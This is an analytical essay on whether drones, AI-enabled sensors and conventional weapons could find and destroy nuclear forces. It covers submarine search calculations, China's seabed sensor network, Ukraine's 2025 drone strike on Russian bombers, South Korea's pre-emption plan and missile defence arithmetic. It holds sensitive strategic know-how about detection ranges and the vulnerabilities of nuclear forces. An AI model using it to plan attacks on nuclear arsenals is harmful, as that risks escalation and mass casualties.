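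A drone using active sonar cannot follow a submarine secretly, but in peacetime it might not need to. The submarine's owner would have to decide whether to disable an unarmed vessel on the high seas, and doing so in a crisis could cause an incident that both sides want to avoid. Open trailing deserves more attention than lasers in orbit, although the drone would first have to find the submarine.

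Sanchez assessed each technology separately, so his results do not rule out a successful combination. A search calculation is a useful further test because it shows how many drones an attacker would need and how much those drones would depend on other sensors.

### Searching ten million square kilometres

Suppose a drone moves at 4 knots (7.4 kilometres an hour) and can detect a submarine up to two kilometres away on either side. In a day it travels about 178 kilometres and searches a strip four kilometres wide, which covers about 710 square kilometres. A thousand drones would need about two weeks to search ten million square kilometres once.

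If the submarine stayed still, the drones would be certain to find it. A moving submarine may enter an area that the drones have already searched. If it moves at random, the chance that the drones detect it within a given time is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the search and T is the time needed to cover the whole area once, about two weeks in this case. The table also shows the chance of detecting every submarine in a fleet of ten.

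| Length of search | Chance of detecting one submarine | Chance of detecting all ten at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 63% | 1% |
| 4 weeks | 86% | 23% |
| 6 weeks | 95% | 60% |
| 8 weeks | 98% | 83% |

These results assume that sensors are perfect within two kilometres and that submarines don't try to escape. They also count a submarine as found even if a drone detected it weeks ago and then lost it. At any moment, the thousand drones cover only about 12,600 square kilometres, so a particular submarine has about a one in 800 chance of being within range. Covering the whole area continuously would take nearly a million drones.

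False alarms would add to the problem. If each drone raised just one a day, the fleet would raise 1,000 a day but detect a real submarine less than once a day on average. Operators could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more submarines.

Satellite data could help direct the drones' search. But a thousand drones spread evenly across the area would be about 100 kilometres apart, and the nearest one would need about five hours on average to reach a reported position. A submarine moving at 5 knots could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 7,000 square kilometres. One drone would take ten days to search that circle, which would keep growing. Aircraft could arrive much sooner, but they would have to operate far from land, and the submarine's own navy might be able to stop them.

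Progress in sonar would help the search gradually. Doubling each drone's range to four kilometres would cut the time for one full search from two weeks to one, but covering the area continuously would still take nearly 250,000 drones. The combination of robotics, autonomy and data analytics would become much more dangerous if drones could detect quiet submarines from 30 kilometres away, since about 4,300 could then watch the whole area. No public evidence suggests that small drones are close to that range.

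### Power, speed and communication

Underwater drones carry much less energy than nuclear submarines. Water resistance rises steeply with speed, so moving faster drains a battery or fuel cell very quickly. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a large drone with an improved power system could run for 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering about 2,780 kilometres, but for little more than a day at 19 kilometres an hour, covering only 560 kilometres.

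The largest drones can go much farther. The table gives figures from Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, and how long each drone could run if it travelled its full range at the listed speed.

| Drone | Length | Speed | Range | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km | 5 days |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km | 33 days |
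| Extra-extra-large drone (China) | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km | 21 days |

The running time for the Chinese drone is probably misleading, since a vehicle is unlikely to achieve its longest range at its highest speed. Long-range drones such as the Orca's predecessor, Echo Voyager, also rely on diesel engines to recharge their batteries, and the engine noise could reveal the drones. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick argues that one quiet enough for trailing would make the drone almost as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

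A submarine can also outrun most drones. If it moved at 30 kilometres an hour for one hour, it would pull 17 kilometres ahead of a Ghost Shark. It would be noisier at that speed, but it could then slow down and change course.

Communication is the hardest problem for drones to avoid. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026) explains that only very low-frequency radio waves penetrate seawater, and that sending them requires antennas kilometres long. A drone can send sound signals, raise a mast or release a buoy, but each of these could reveal it. If it stays silent, it has to navigate, recognise the submarine and respond to its movements without help. Furgolle describes the technology for such fully autonomous military missions as still embryonic.

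Drones could take turns trailing a submarine, but nobody would know in advance where the next one should wait. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call a replacement from ten kilometres away, which he considers generous because the signal would have to be loud. Spacing drones ten kilometres apart over ten million square kilometres would require about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. Longer battery life would reduce the number under repair, but only a longer communication range would reduce the 100,000 waiting in the water. That would require a louder signal, which the submarine could detect more easily.

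### Straits and ports

Submarines are much easier for an attacker to detect where they have to pass through a narrow area. The Miyako Strait, between the Japanese islands of Miyako and Okinawa, is about 250 kilometres wide and is the main route from the East China Sea to the Philippine Sea. A line of 63 drones, each with a detection range of two kilometres, would reach across it, whereas 1,000 drones still needed two weeks in the open-ocean example.

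Larger sensors on the seabed can detect submarines much farther away. Stefanick reproduces estimates from a 2021 Chinese study of how well American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the strait. Broadband detection uses the overall noise level, while narrowband detection uses particular tones from machinery.

| Sonar | Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
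| Towed behind a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

Five seabed arrays would be enough to cover the strait if each could detect a slow submarine from 30 kilometres away, but it would take 25 if the range fell to five kilometres. Shallow water would reduce the range further, and the defender could jam the sensors or cut their cables.

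After detecting a submarine in a strait, an attacker must still follow it into the ocean beyond, but aircraft or attack submarines can start from its recent position. Combining robotics, autonomy and big data analytics for this purpose is more plausible than using them to search an entire ocean.

Ports are an even better place to start trailing a submarine, because satellites can detect when it leaves and an attack submarine or drone waiting outside can follow it immediately. To counter this, navies search behind their own missile submarines for anything following them, a practice known as delousing. A submarine can make this easier by passing over friendly seabed sensors, which have a good chance of detecting a pursuer.

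An attacker might instead try to attach a tracking device to the hull in port. Stefanick considers this very unlikely to work, because the defender can guard the port and inspect the hull with underwater robots. A signal strong enough for the attacker to use would also be easy for the defender to detect. Navies still have reason to worry about port security. Peck (2026) reported in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* that the US Navy was seeking better protection for its missile submarines and the shore facilities that support them.

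### Open oceans and protected waters

American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. They are extremely quiet and rarely need help from other ships. An attacker would first have to find them, and the search calculation shows how difficult that would be.

Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay closer to home, in protected areas called bastions. Russia uses the Barents and Kara seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China is believed to use parts of the South China, Yellow and East China seas. Each country's bastions cover about three million square kilometres, which makes them easier to search than the areas American submarines use, but they are also much more dangerous to enter.

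Stefanick calculates how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five missile submarines in such a bastion. He assumes that each attack submarine moves at ten kilometres an hour and can detect its target from up to ten kilometres away, and that nobody tries to stop them. Even if the Americans knew which part of the bastion each target was in, they would need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of detecting any given one. The chance of detecting all five would be 77 per cent after 180 days, but only about 10 per cent after 60 days.

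Searching the Russian and Chinese bastions at the same time would occupy 20 attack submarines. The United States had only 50 at the end of fiscal year 2022, and in a war over Taiwan it would urgently need them for other tasks. To avoid a long search, the United States would have to start trailing the missile submarines in peacetime.

The searchers would also have to avoid detection. If defending sensors were three times as likely as the attack submarine to make a detection in any given hour, the defenders would have a 75 per cent chance of making the first one. They could then send aircraft or ships after the intruder, or use remotely controlled mines. They can use active sonar freely because their sensors don't need to be hidden.

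Decoys would slow the search further. If a searcher met a false target once in every 24 hours of searching and took 24 hours to check it, the search would take twice as long, or 360 days instead of 180 in Stefanick's example. A simple decoy can play a recording of a real submarine. Russia is developing a more sophisticated decoy, Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine's movements and sounds and has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres.

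Stefanick concludes that new undersea technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them over the next 20 years. His reasoning is convincing for bastions, where the defender can recharge drones nearby and connect sensors to shore by cable, but it depends on the defender having competent crews and reliable equipment. It is also unclear how quiet China's submarines have become. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged China's main type of missile submarine to be noisier than older Russian attack submarines, but several later assessments suggest considerable improvement.

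### China's Transparent Ocean programme

China is building the most ambitious publicly known undersea surveillance network. The oceanographer Wu Lixin proposed the Transparent Ocean project around 2014, according to Ground News' *China Mapping Ocean Floor for Submarine Warfare, Reuters Finds*. The Reuters investigation it summarises found that more than 40 Chinese vessels had mapped the seabed and placed hundreds of sensors across the Pacific, Indian and Arctic oceans. Mckenzie (2026), who reported the story, described one research ship that travelled back and forth near Taiwan, Guam and parts of the Indian Ocean in 2024 and 2025. The ship also visited powerful sensors near Japan that can identify underwater objects.

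Horowitz describes the planned network as having five layers:

- sensors on the seabed, connected by cables
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile phone networks or sound
- ships and aircraft
- satellites that observe the ocean
- AI software, known as the "Deep Blue Brain", that combines the data

Much of the information would be useful even if the software never worked as planned. Temperature and salinity measurements help a navy predict where its sonar will work well, and seabed maps help its own submarines navigate and hide.

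Analysts disagree about how advanced the programme is. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, point to a Chinese-Russian exercise in August 2025 in which the two navies shared ocean data and tracks in real time. They see it as an early demonstration of an automated network that China plans to extend across several oceans. However, the exercise took place near the Russian port of Vladivostok, so it is weak evidence of what China could do in the middle of the Pacific. Horowitz thinks the sensors and software are still in research and prototyping. He doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent, because communicating under water is so difficult, though he considers technical breakthroughs possible.

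Even if a seabed array could detect a quiet submarine from 30 kilometres away, covering ten million square kilometres would take about 4,300 arrays. China has reportedly placed hundreds of sensors over a much larger area, and many of them probably measure water conditions rather than detect submarines. China could still monitor important routes. Chinascope reports that there are sensor arrays east of Japan and the Philippines, around Guam and along an underwater ridge in the Indian Ocean.

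For now, the programme threatens American attack submarines near China more than it threatens American missile submarines. That matters for a war over Taiwan, but the programme's effect on nuclear stability is mixed. Sensors in the South China Sea would strengthen China's second-strike force by making it harder for the United States to trail Chinese missile submarines. But American officials may see them as preparation for a wider search, particularly if China adds more far from its coast.

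### Fleets with one submarine at sea

Britain usually has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to trail only that one. If the attacker had a 20 per cent chance of trailing any given submarine at a particular moment, the chance of trailing every submarine at sea would be 20 per cent with one at sea but about one in ten million with ten, assuming the outcomes are independent.

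Britain's one submarine on patrol can still hide in the Atlantic, and an attacker who wrongly believed it had found the submarine could face nuclear retaliation. But with only one submarine at sea, Britain has much less protection against a single failure, such as a mechanical fault that makes the submarine noisy or a drone outside its port that goes unnoticed. Sending out a second submarine in a crisis would reduce the chance of losing both to 4 per cent, if one was ready to sail. France and India also have small submarine fleets.

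A large fleet is less vulnerable to the failure of individual submarines, but a secret breakthrough in detection could expose them all at once. Sanchez's and Stefanick's findings suggest that such a breakthrough is unlikely in the next couple of decades, but they don't rule it out. If it happened, a government that relies entirely on submarines, as Britain does, would have no other nuclear forces to fall back on.

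## Striking nuclear forces with drones and other non-nuclear weapons

An attacker who has found a nuclear weapon still has to reach and destroy it. For decades that usually required another nuclear weapon, because missiles were too inaccurate to destroy the target with ordinary explosives. Drones and conventional missiles can now hit a particular aircraft or vehicle hundreds of kilometres away. Strategists call their use against nuclear forces conventional counterforce. These weapons can destroy bombers, radars and other soft targets at known locations. Public evidence does not suggest that they could disarm a country whose missiles are in silos, hidden on mobile launchers or at sea.

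### Why a non-nuclear attack could be tempting

A government that would never use nuclear weapons first might still consider a conventional attack on an opponent's nuclear forces. Such an attack would kill far fewer people than a nuclear one and would not break the record of non-use that dates from 1945. The attacker might also hope that the victim would not dare to respond with nuclear weapons. States other than the nine with nuclear weapons can make such an attack too. Ukraine and South Korea, the two main cases, have no nuclear weapons.

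A country whose nuclear forces are attacked with non-nuclear weapons may see little difference from a nuclear attack. It loses a launcher whichever kind of warhead destroys it, and in the first minutes it cannot be sure that nuclear warheads will not follow. Russia's official nuclear policy, last updated in 2024, allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), Russia might use nuclear weapons if an adversary disabled military infrastructure that Russia's nuclear forces need in order to respond, or if it had reliable data that a massive attack by aircraft, missiles or drones had crossed its border. It is unclear whether Russia's actual war plans have changed.

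Many experts doubt that conventional weapons could eliminate a nuclear arsenal. Bowers (2022), in *Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia*, accepts that the obstacles are large, but argues that what matters is how the opponent perceives the threat and responds to it. He thinks China is probably building new missile silos partly because of what American conventional weapons might become able to do. He also sees some reason for optimism, because the United States and China face each other across an ocean and neither can invade the other. He argues that a clash between them therefore has fewer natural routes to nuclear war than one between the Cold War armies in Europe.

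### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones in an operation it called Spiderweb. The drones took off inside Russia, which put bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine within reach. Ukraine listed the targets as Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the far north, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo. Other accounts add a fifth base, Ukrainka, in the Russian Far East. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) found that all the aircraft confirmed as destroyed had been at Belaya or Olenya.

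Estimates of the losses differ widely, partly because some include damaged aircraft and others count only wrecks. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* compared satellite images with drone footage in the first days after the attack. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites a higher count from the defence intelligence company Janes.

| Basis of the estimate | Aircraft |
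|---|---|
| Ukraine's claim | 41 damaged or destroyed |
| Drone footage, according to The Insider | Up to 23 destroyed |
| Janes, as cited by Missile Matters | At least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged |
| Satellite images, according to The Insider | 15 destroyed |
| Officials' statements and images, according to Liang | 12 destroyed |
| American officials, as cited by Liang | About 10 destroyed |

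Liang's 12 aircraft are seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four Tu-22M3 intermediate-range bombers and one cargo aircraft. Almost a year later, Kristensen and colleagues also counted seven Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s destroyed in satellite images, and mentioned one more Tu-95 that was reportedly damaged. By that count, Ukraine used about ten drones for each aircraft confirmed destroyed.

It is unclear how autonomous the drones were. They were first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers through an onboard camera. Xataka On's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* reports that the explosive charges went off automatically at the target, but this is limited autonomy and the evidence for it is weak. Big data analytics was hardly necessary, because anyone can find a large bomber at a known base in commercial satellite images. The attack therefore tested only the last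 two steps of the attack chain and provides almost no evidence about whether an attacker could find and track hidden weapons.

### Why the bombers were easy targets

Russia has about 100 military airfields, but only about a quarter have runways long enough for its heavy bombers, and four were suitable as permanent bases. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that Russia had spread its bombers among these four after earlier attacks on Engels, its main base in the west. The aircraft stood close together in the open. Russian commanders had discussed building shelters since 2022, but a few days before Ukraine’s drone attack the defence minister was still looking at a model of one, a partly open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone.

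The New START treaty allowed Russia to build hangars for its bombers as long as they did not interfere with counting the aircraft. Starchak mainly blames inertia for the lack of shelters. Russian planners assumed that nobody would attack part of the country's nuclear force, because that might provoke a nuclear response. They also worried that hangars would slow the bombers down and tie them to fewer bases.

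Accounts differ on how exposed the aircraft were. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an image analyst who said three of the destroyed Tu-22M3s were in hardened shelters. If that is right, a hardened shelter with an open front or a weak door may protect an aircraft much less than the word "hardened" suggests.

### How Russia responded

Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. Starchak concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war. He points out that these bombers had become ordinary military targets because Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

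One case cannot support such a general conclusion. Ukraine destroyed a small part of Russia's nuclear force and had no nuclear weapons to use against the rest. If the United States had destroyed the same 11 bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether this was the start of a disarming strike. Russia's written policy also allowed for restraint, because its condition about a massive attack refers to weapons crossing the border, and these drones took off inside Russia.

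The clearest effect was on where Russia keeps its bombers. By early 2026 a large majority of the Tu-95s were at Ukrainka, with only one or two at each of the other main bases. The newer Tu-160s were scattered among several airfields. Zoria (2026), in *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed*, reported a December count by open-source analysts, who considered only 24 of 55 Tu-95s active. Twenty-two of the active bombers were about 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine. If the analysts are right, the estimate of about 60 Russian long-range bombers overstates how many are ready to fly.

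Russia keeps most of its bombers at one base far from Ukraine. The distance makes them safer from a conventional Ukrainian attack, but concentrating them makes them more vulnerable to an opponent with long-range missiles and probably easier to destroy in a nuclear attack.

Ukraine has continued its attacks. In July 2026 it said drones had flown 800 kilometres to destroy another Tu-95 at Engels (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Ukraine Says SBU Destroyed Tu-95 Bomber 800 km Inside Russia*). The losses have not stopped Russia's own air raids. A raid on 8 September needed only six bombers (Axe 2026, *Russia just accidentally crashed its first Tu-95 bomber in 11 years*).

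Starchak estimated that at one new bomber a year, Russia would need at least seven years to replace seven Tu-95s. He thinks it might compensate by strengthening its land-based or submarine missiles instead, and that outsiders would struggle to see how much it had done so. A conventional attack on old and fairly unimportant aircraft could therefore still contribute to an arms race.

### What the losses meant for nuclear retaliation

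Russia last declared its strategic missiles and bombers in September 2022, when it listed 540. Seven Tu-95s are 1.3 per cent of these. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases. The other 1,600 or so are on land-based and submarine missiles, so Russia could still have retaliated on an enormous scale if Ukraine had destroyed all of Russia's bombers.

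Bombers are also the part of its nuclear force that Russia relies on least for retaliation. They take hours to reach their targets, and Russia does not normally keep nuclear weapons on board. Missile Matters argues that Russia probably does not expect its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war and depends on submarines and mobile missiles for its second strike. By that reasoning, the attack damaged Russia's conventional forces more than its nuclear deterrent.

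An attack on a missile submarine in port would be much more serious. If Russia's 13 submarines shared their 704 deployed warheads equally, each would carry about 54. The Tu-95 versions now in service can each carry six to 14 cruise missiles, so seven bombers could carry 42 to 98. One hit on a submarine might therefore remove about as many weapons as Ukraine's whole operation did in theory, and they would come from the force whose survival matters most to Russia. Starchak warns that submarines at their piers and missile systems with known coordinates could be the next targets.

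Other nuclear-armed states face this problem too. After the attack, the head of the US Air Force publicly wondered what the United States would do if it were attacked in the same way. Starchak also asks how a government would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. A nuclear-armed state that lost several bombers during a crisis might blame its main rival for someone else's attack.

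### The attacks on warning radars

Ukraine had attacked another part of Russia's nuclear system a year earlier. On 22 May 2024 its drones struck a site at Armavir, in southern Russia, with two large radars that detect ballistic missiles. Satellite images later confirmed damage to at least one of them. A few days later Ukraine targeted a radar near Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports signs of fire around that site but no visible damage to the radar.

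A Ukrainian intelligence source said the Russian radars at Armavir and Orsk were monitoring Ukrainian forces in the south. In the commentary *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, the physicist and nuclear policy specialist Acton (2024) finds this only partly convincing. The Armavir radar could probably detect some of the ballistic missiles that Ukraine fired towards Crimea, but those missiles were already getting through. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russia in the war.

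Russia needs these radars to detect an American nuclear attack in time to launch its own missiles. It had other sensors, so the damage probably did not weaken its warning system much. Acton worried that Russian leaders might expect further attacks, or suspect that Washington had ordered the first ones to prepare for a nuclear war. He thought Russia was unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons, but might raise the alert level of its forces to discourage more attacks. American officials formally told Ukraine they were concerned, and a Russian deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical response".

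These attacks destroyed no nuclear weapon, but they may have carried more risk than the attack on the bombers, because a government that loses its radars, unlike one that loses a few bombers, may have to guess what is happening. Russia is not alone in treating such an attack as extremely serious. Acton points out that President Trump's first administration threatened that it might use nuclear weapons if someone attacked American warning systems.

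### What a true swarm would add

In a true swarm, drones exchange information and adjust to one another. No published evidence shows that the 117 drones in Ukraine's attack did this, although commentators often describe large drone attacks as swarms.

Coordination can help a swarm destroy more targets, but it does not make up for unreliable drones. Suppose 40 drones reach a base with 40 aircraft, and each drone always destroys the aircraft it attacks. If every drone picks an aircraft at random, some will pick the same one, and on average they will destroy about 25. If they can divide the aircraft among themselves, they will destroy all 40. But if each drone has only a 50 per cent chance of success, coordination raises the average from about 16 to 20. The gain would be larger if the drones could tell which aircraft others had already destroyed.

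Swarms could matter more against mobile launchers, where tracking is the attacker's weakest step. Many drones could watch different roads and take turns tracking a launcher as it moves. But if each drone can watch everything within one kilometre, covering the 5,000 square kilometres that a launcher could reach in an hour would take about 1,600 drones. Watching only the 855 kilometres of road in the earlier Chinese example would take about 430. The attacker would need that many for each launcher it lost track of, and the drones would have to survive over defended territory long enough to do this.

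Johnson (2020) argues in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare* that AI will improve the range, accuracy, numbers, coordination and speed of weapons all at once. He fears this could put nuclear-armed states in "use-them-or-lose-them" situations. Leaders who see a swarm approaching a missile base may have only minutes to decide whether to fire the missiles, and they cannot know which targets the drones' software will select. Johnson also warns that autonomous weapons may be unreliable. A swarm sent to destroy conventional missiles might attack nuclear ones because its software could not tell them apart.

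In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson suggests that states will find it hard to make themselves less vulnerable to autonomous weapons without also improving their ability to strike first. For example, a country that fears drone swarms may want missiles that can destroy the drones before they take off. He acknowledges that much of this debate is speculative, because nobody has seen how AI affects deterrence in a real nuclear crisis.

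The Cipher Brief cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine has begun to use AI-powered drone swarms in combat, and describes other systems as in advanced testing. Britain's Defence Investment Plan also promises AI-enabled swarms. But RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that people often invoke swarming with little understanding of what is possible today. Small swarms in Ukraine are evidence that drones can coordinate near a front line, but an attack on a nuclear force would require them to coordinate deep inside a large country, against some of its best-defended sites.

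### Range, payload, jamming and hardened targets

Ukraine's attacks show that drones can fly 800 kilometres and destroy a bomber, and can probably reach targets 1,500 kilometres away. That is enough to cover all of North Korea, but not all of Russia or China. Drones launched from inside the target country do not need long range, but Ukraine took a year and a half to prepare such an attack. An attacker could not improvise one in a crisis, and if the target country discovered any part of the plan, it might put its whole nuclear force on alert.

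Long-range drones are also slow. At 200 kilometres an hour, a drone needs four hours to fly 800 kilometres, and in that time a mobile launcher could drive 160 kilometres. A ballistic missile fired from 500 kilometres away arrives in about six minutes, during which the launcher could travel only four kilometres. Slow drones are therefore best suited to stationary targets, unless other sensors can keep updating them on a moving target's position.

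The payload an attacker needs depends on the target. A small charge can destroy a bomber because aircraft have thin skins and may be full of fuel, as some of the Russian bombers were. Mobile launchers and radar antennas are similarly fragile.

Missile silos are much harder to destroy. By the approximation used earlier, a conventional warhead equivalent to two tonnes of explosive would have a lethal radius of only about four metres against a strong Russian silo. The formula is rough at this scale, and a warhead designed to penetrate concrete works differently from a blast in the open, but the attacker would still need a nearly direct hit. Small drones carry far too little explosive to threaten a closed silo.

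Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, or block the satellite signals it uses to navigate. A drone that can recognise its target without help is harder to jam, but the defender can try to fool its software. Satellite images of the Savasleyka air base, about 420 miles (680 kilometres) inside Russia, have shown fake MiG-31 aircraft painted on the ground and tyres piled on the real ones. Ukraine nevertheless said in November 2026 that it had hit five aircraft there, according to Cole's *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets*.

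A defence that works against one drone will probably work against most others with the same radio or software, so many could fail at once. An attacker might accept this risk when trying to destroy a few bombers, since the worst result is a failed raid. The risk is much harder to accept in a disarming strike, where failure could lead to nuclear retaliation.

### South Korea's plan

South Korea has gone further than any other non-nuclear state in planning to attack an opponent's nuclear forces. Bowers and Hiim, in a 2021 article in the journal *International Security*, describe a strategy with three parts:

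- Kill Chain, which would detect preparations for a North Korean missile launch and destroy the missiles before they could take off
- Korean Air and Missile Defense, which would intercept missiles that South Korea had failed to destroy
- Korean Massive Punishment and Retaliation, which would strike North Korea's leaders and military headquarters after an attack

The government planned to spend about $28 billion on these capabilities between 2020 and 2024, compared with $7 billion in its plan for 2016 to 2020. Bowers and Hiim see the strategy mainly as insurance against abandonment by the United States. It would give South Korea some ability to deter the North on its own, and its missiles would help it build a nuclear arsenal sooner if it ever decided to.

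South Korea would find it very hard to destroy North Korea's missiles before they are launched. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that the North has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. South Korea probably could not tell which missiles had nuclear warheads, so it would have to attack all of them. Its original plan allowed 30 minutes from detecting preparations for a launch to destroying the launcher. By 2018, an American general estimated that North Korea could launch a missile in about 12 minutes.

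Bowers and Hiim thought that four new radar satellites, planned for 2023 to 2025, might give South Korea continuous coverage of the peninsula. That looks optimistic, because in the Congressional Budget Office's study, a commander with five radar satellites would still have waited about 45 minutes on average for a detailed image. Drones would have to fill the gaps, and North Korea would try to shoot them down.

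South Korea might also have too few weapons for the first few minutes. Bowers and Hiim estimate that its F-15K fighters could fire 86 long-range cruise missiles in a first strike. One missile from each of the 60 ground launchers listed in official documents would bring the total to 146, fewer than the 200 possible targets. Ships, submarines and other aircraft could add more, but only about 30 per cent of the navy may be available at any one time. Many of the targets are in tunnels or other hardened shelters, and North Korea has thousands of these.

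Suppose South Korea overcame all this and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If 60 of the 200 carried one nuclear missile each, an average of six would survive. The chance of destroying all 60 would be about one in 550 if the outcomes were independent. Missile defences might stop some of these missiles, but South Korea could not count on stopping all that were launched.

A weak capability may still have some deterrent value. Bowers and Hiim argue that North Korea's leaders cannot be certain that a South Korean attack would fail, and that even a small chance of losing their arsenal might make them more cautious. Optimists make the same argument about nuclear retaliation.

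### How North Korea has responded

The plan also gives North Korea a reason to build a force that is harder to destroy, and doing so costs North Korea less than it costs South Korea to keep up. Bowers and Hiim call this the "design around" problem. North Korea has practised launching several missiles at once and developed missiles with less predictable paths. *Missiles, Preemption, and the Risk of Nuclear War on the Korean Peninsula* (Panda, 2024) lists more recent projects, including missiles launched from trains, silos and the bottom of lakes. North Korea probably lacks enough nuclear material to arm all of these in large numbers, but South Korea has to plan for each of them.

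The greater danger is that, in a crisis, North Korea's leaders might fire their short-range nuclear missiles first because they think South Korea is about to attack. They might hold back the longer-range ones to deter the United States. South Korea would have trouble convincing them that its aims were limited, because an attack on the nuclear force would hit hundreds of military targets. South Korea's threat to kill North Korea's leaders adds to the danger, because leaders who expect to die have little reason to show restraint and may avoid negotiating by telephone or radio for fear of revealing where they are.

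Bowers and Hiim warned that North Korea might respond by giving commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with the leadership. North Korea took a step toward this in September 2022, when it adopted a law under which, according to Panda, an attack on its leader or nuclear command system could lead to an "automatic and immediate" nuclear response. The law may be partly a bluff, and it is also a reaction to American capabilities, but it is the best evidence that conventional threats can make a nuclear force more dangerous.

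According to Panda, North and South Korea each have plans that give the other a reason to shoot first. South Korea intends to destroy the North's missiles before they can be launched. North Korea intends to use nuclear weapons early against radars, command posts and airfields with stealth fighters, which South Korea would need for its attack.

North Korea would have reason to fear a disarming strike even without South Korea's plan, because the United States has long been able to threaten the North's leaders and weapons. Bowers also thinks South Korea is highly unlikely to respond to a major attack without American involvement. He still calls conventional counterforce a sensible choice for Seoul, given the alternatives. He expects South Korea to keep its precision weapons even if the North's nuclear threat subsides, because its army is shrinking and the weapons would be useful in a conflict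 with China.

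## Missile defence, production costs and the complete disarming strike

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its silos, mobile launchers and submarines in a single attack, then intercept any missiles that survived. Public evidence suggests that no state can do this to Russia, China or the United States today. Some researchers think AI could make the necessary satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheap enough to build all of them by the mid-2030s. The need for factories, flight tests and rocket launches would probably limit the savings, but governments may react to the possibility long before anyone builds such a system.

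### Why missile defence matters more after a first strike

If the attacker fires two interceptors at each missile that the victim launches in retaliation, and each interceptor independently has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. In the earlier example of 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, 41 launchers survived when every step of the attack worked 90 per cent of the time, so about ten missiles would get through. When every step worked 99 per cent of the time, five launchers survived, so about one missile would get through.

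The attacker would also need far fewer interceptors. Firing two at each missile takes 200 interceptors against 100 missiles, but only ten against five. The main American system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. Moric (2025), in *Dome of Delusion*, puts their success rate in scripted tests at 56 per cent. If each interceptor had an even chance of hitting its target, about 78 out of 100 missiles would get through. If only five missiles were left, the United States could fire eight or nine interceptors at each, and the chance of any getting through would be about 1 per cent.

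A defence that could do little against a full attack might therefore stop most of a weakened one.

An attacker could not rely on that 1 per cent, however, because it applies to missiles that each carry one warhead and no decoys. In space there is almost no air to slow a light decoy, so it moves like a warhead. If each of the five missiles carried five warheads and ten decoys, the interceptors would face 75 objects. If the defender fired its 44 interceptors at these objects at random, about 18 of the 25 warheads would get through.

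### Adding up the whole force

The table compares two attacks on a hypothetical state with 100 silos, 100 mobile launchers and five missile submarines at sea, each carrying 12 missiles. In both, two warheads have a 96 per cent chance of destroying a silo, which is Press's estimate. In the first, the attacker also has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each mobile launcher and a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. In the second, the chances are 59 per cent for each launcher and 20 per cent for each submarine.

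| Average number of missiles | Very successful attack | Less successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving in silos | 4 | 4 |
| Surviving on mobile launchers | 5 | 41 |
| Surviving on submarines | 6 | 48 |
| Total surviving, out of 260 | 15 | 93 |
| Getting past two interceptors each | about 4 | about 23 |

Even in the first attack, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives with all 12 of its missiles. The calculation also assumes that the victim does not fire its silo missiles before the attacking warheads land.

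### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar its opponent spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one, and the opponent can defeat the defence by building more missiles. In 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, said that a missile defence had to work, survive an attack and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defence should cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it.

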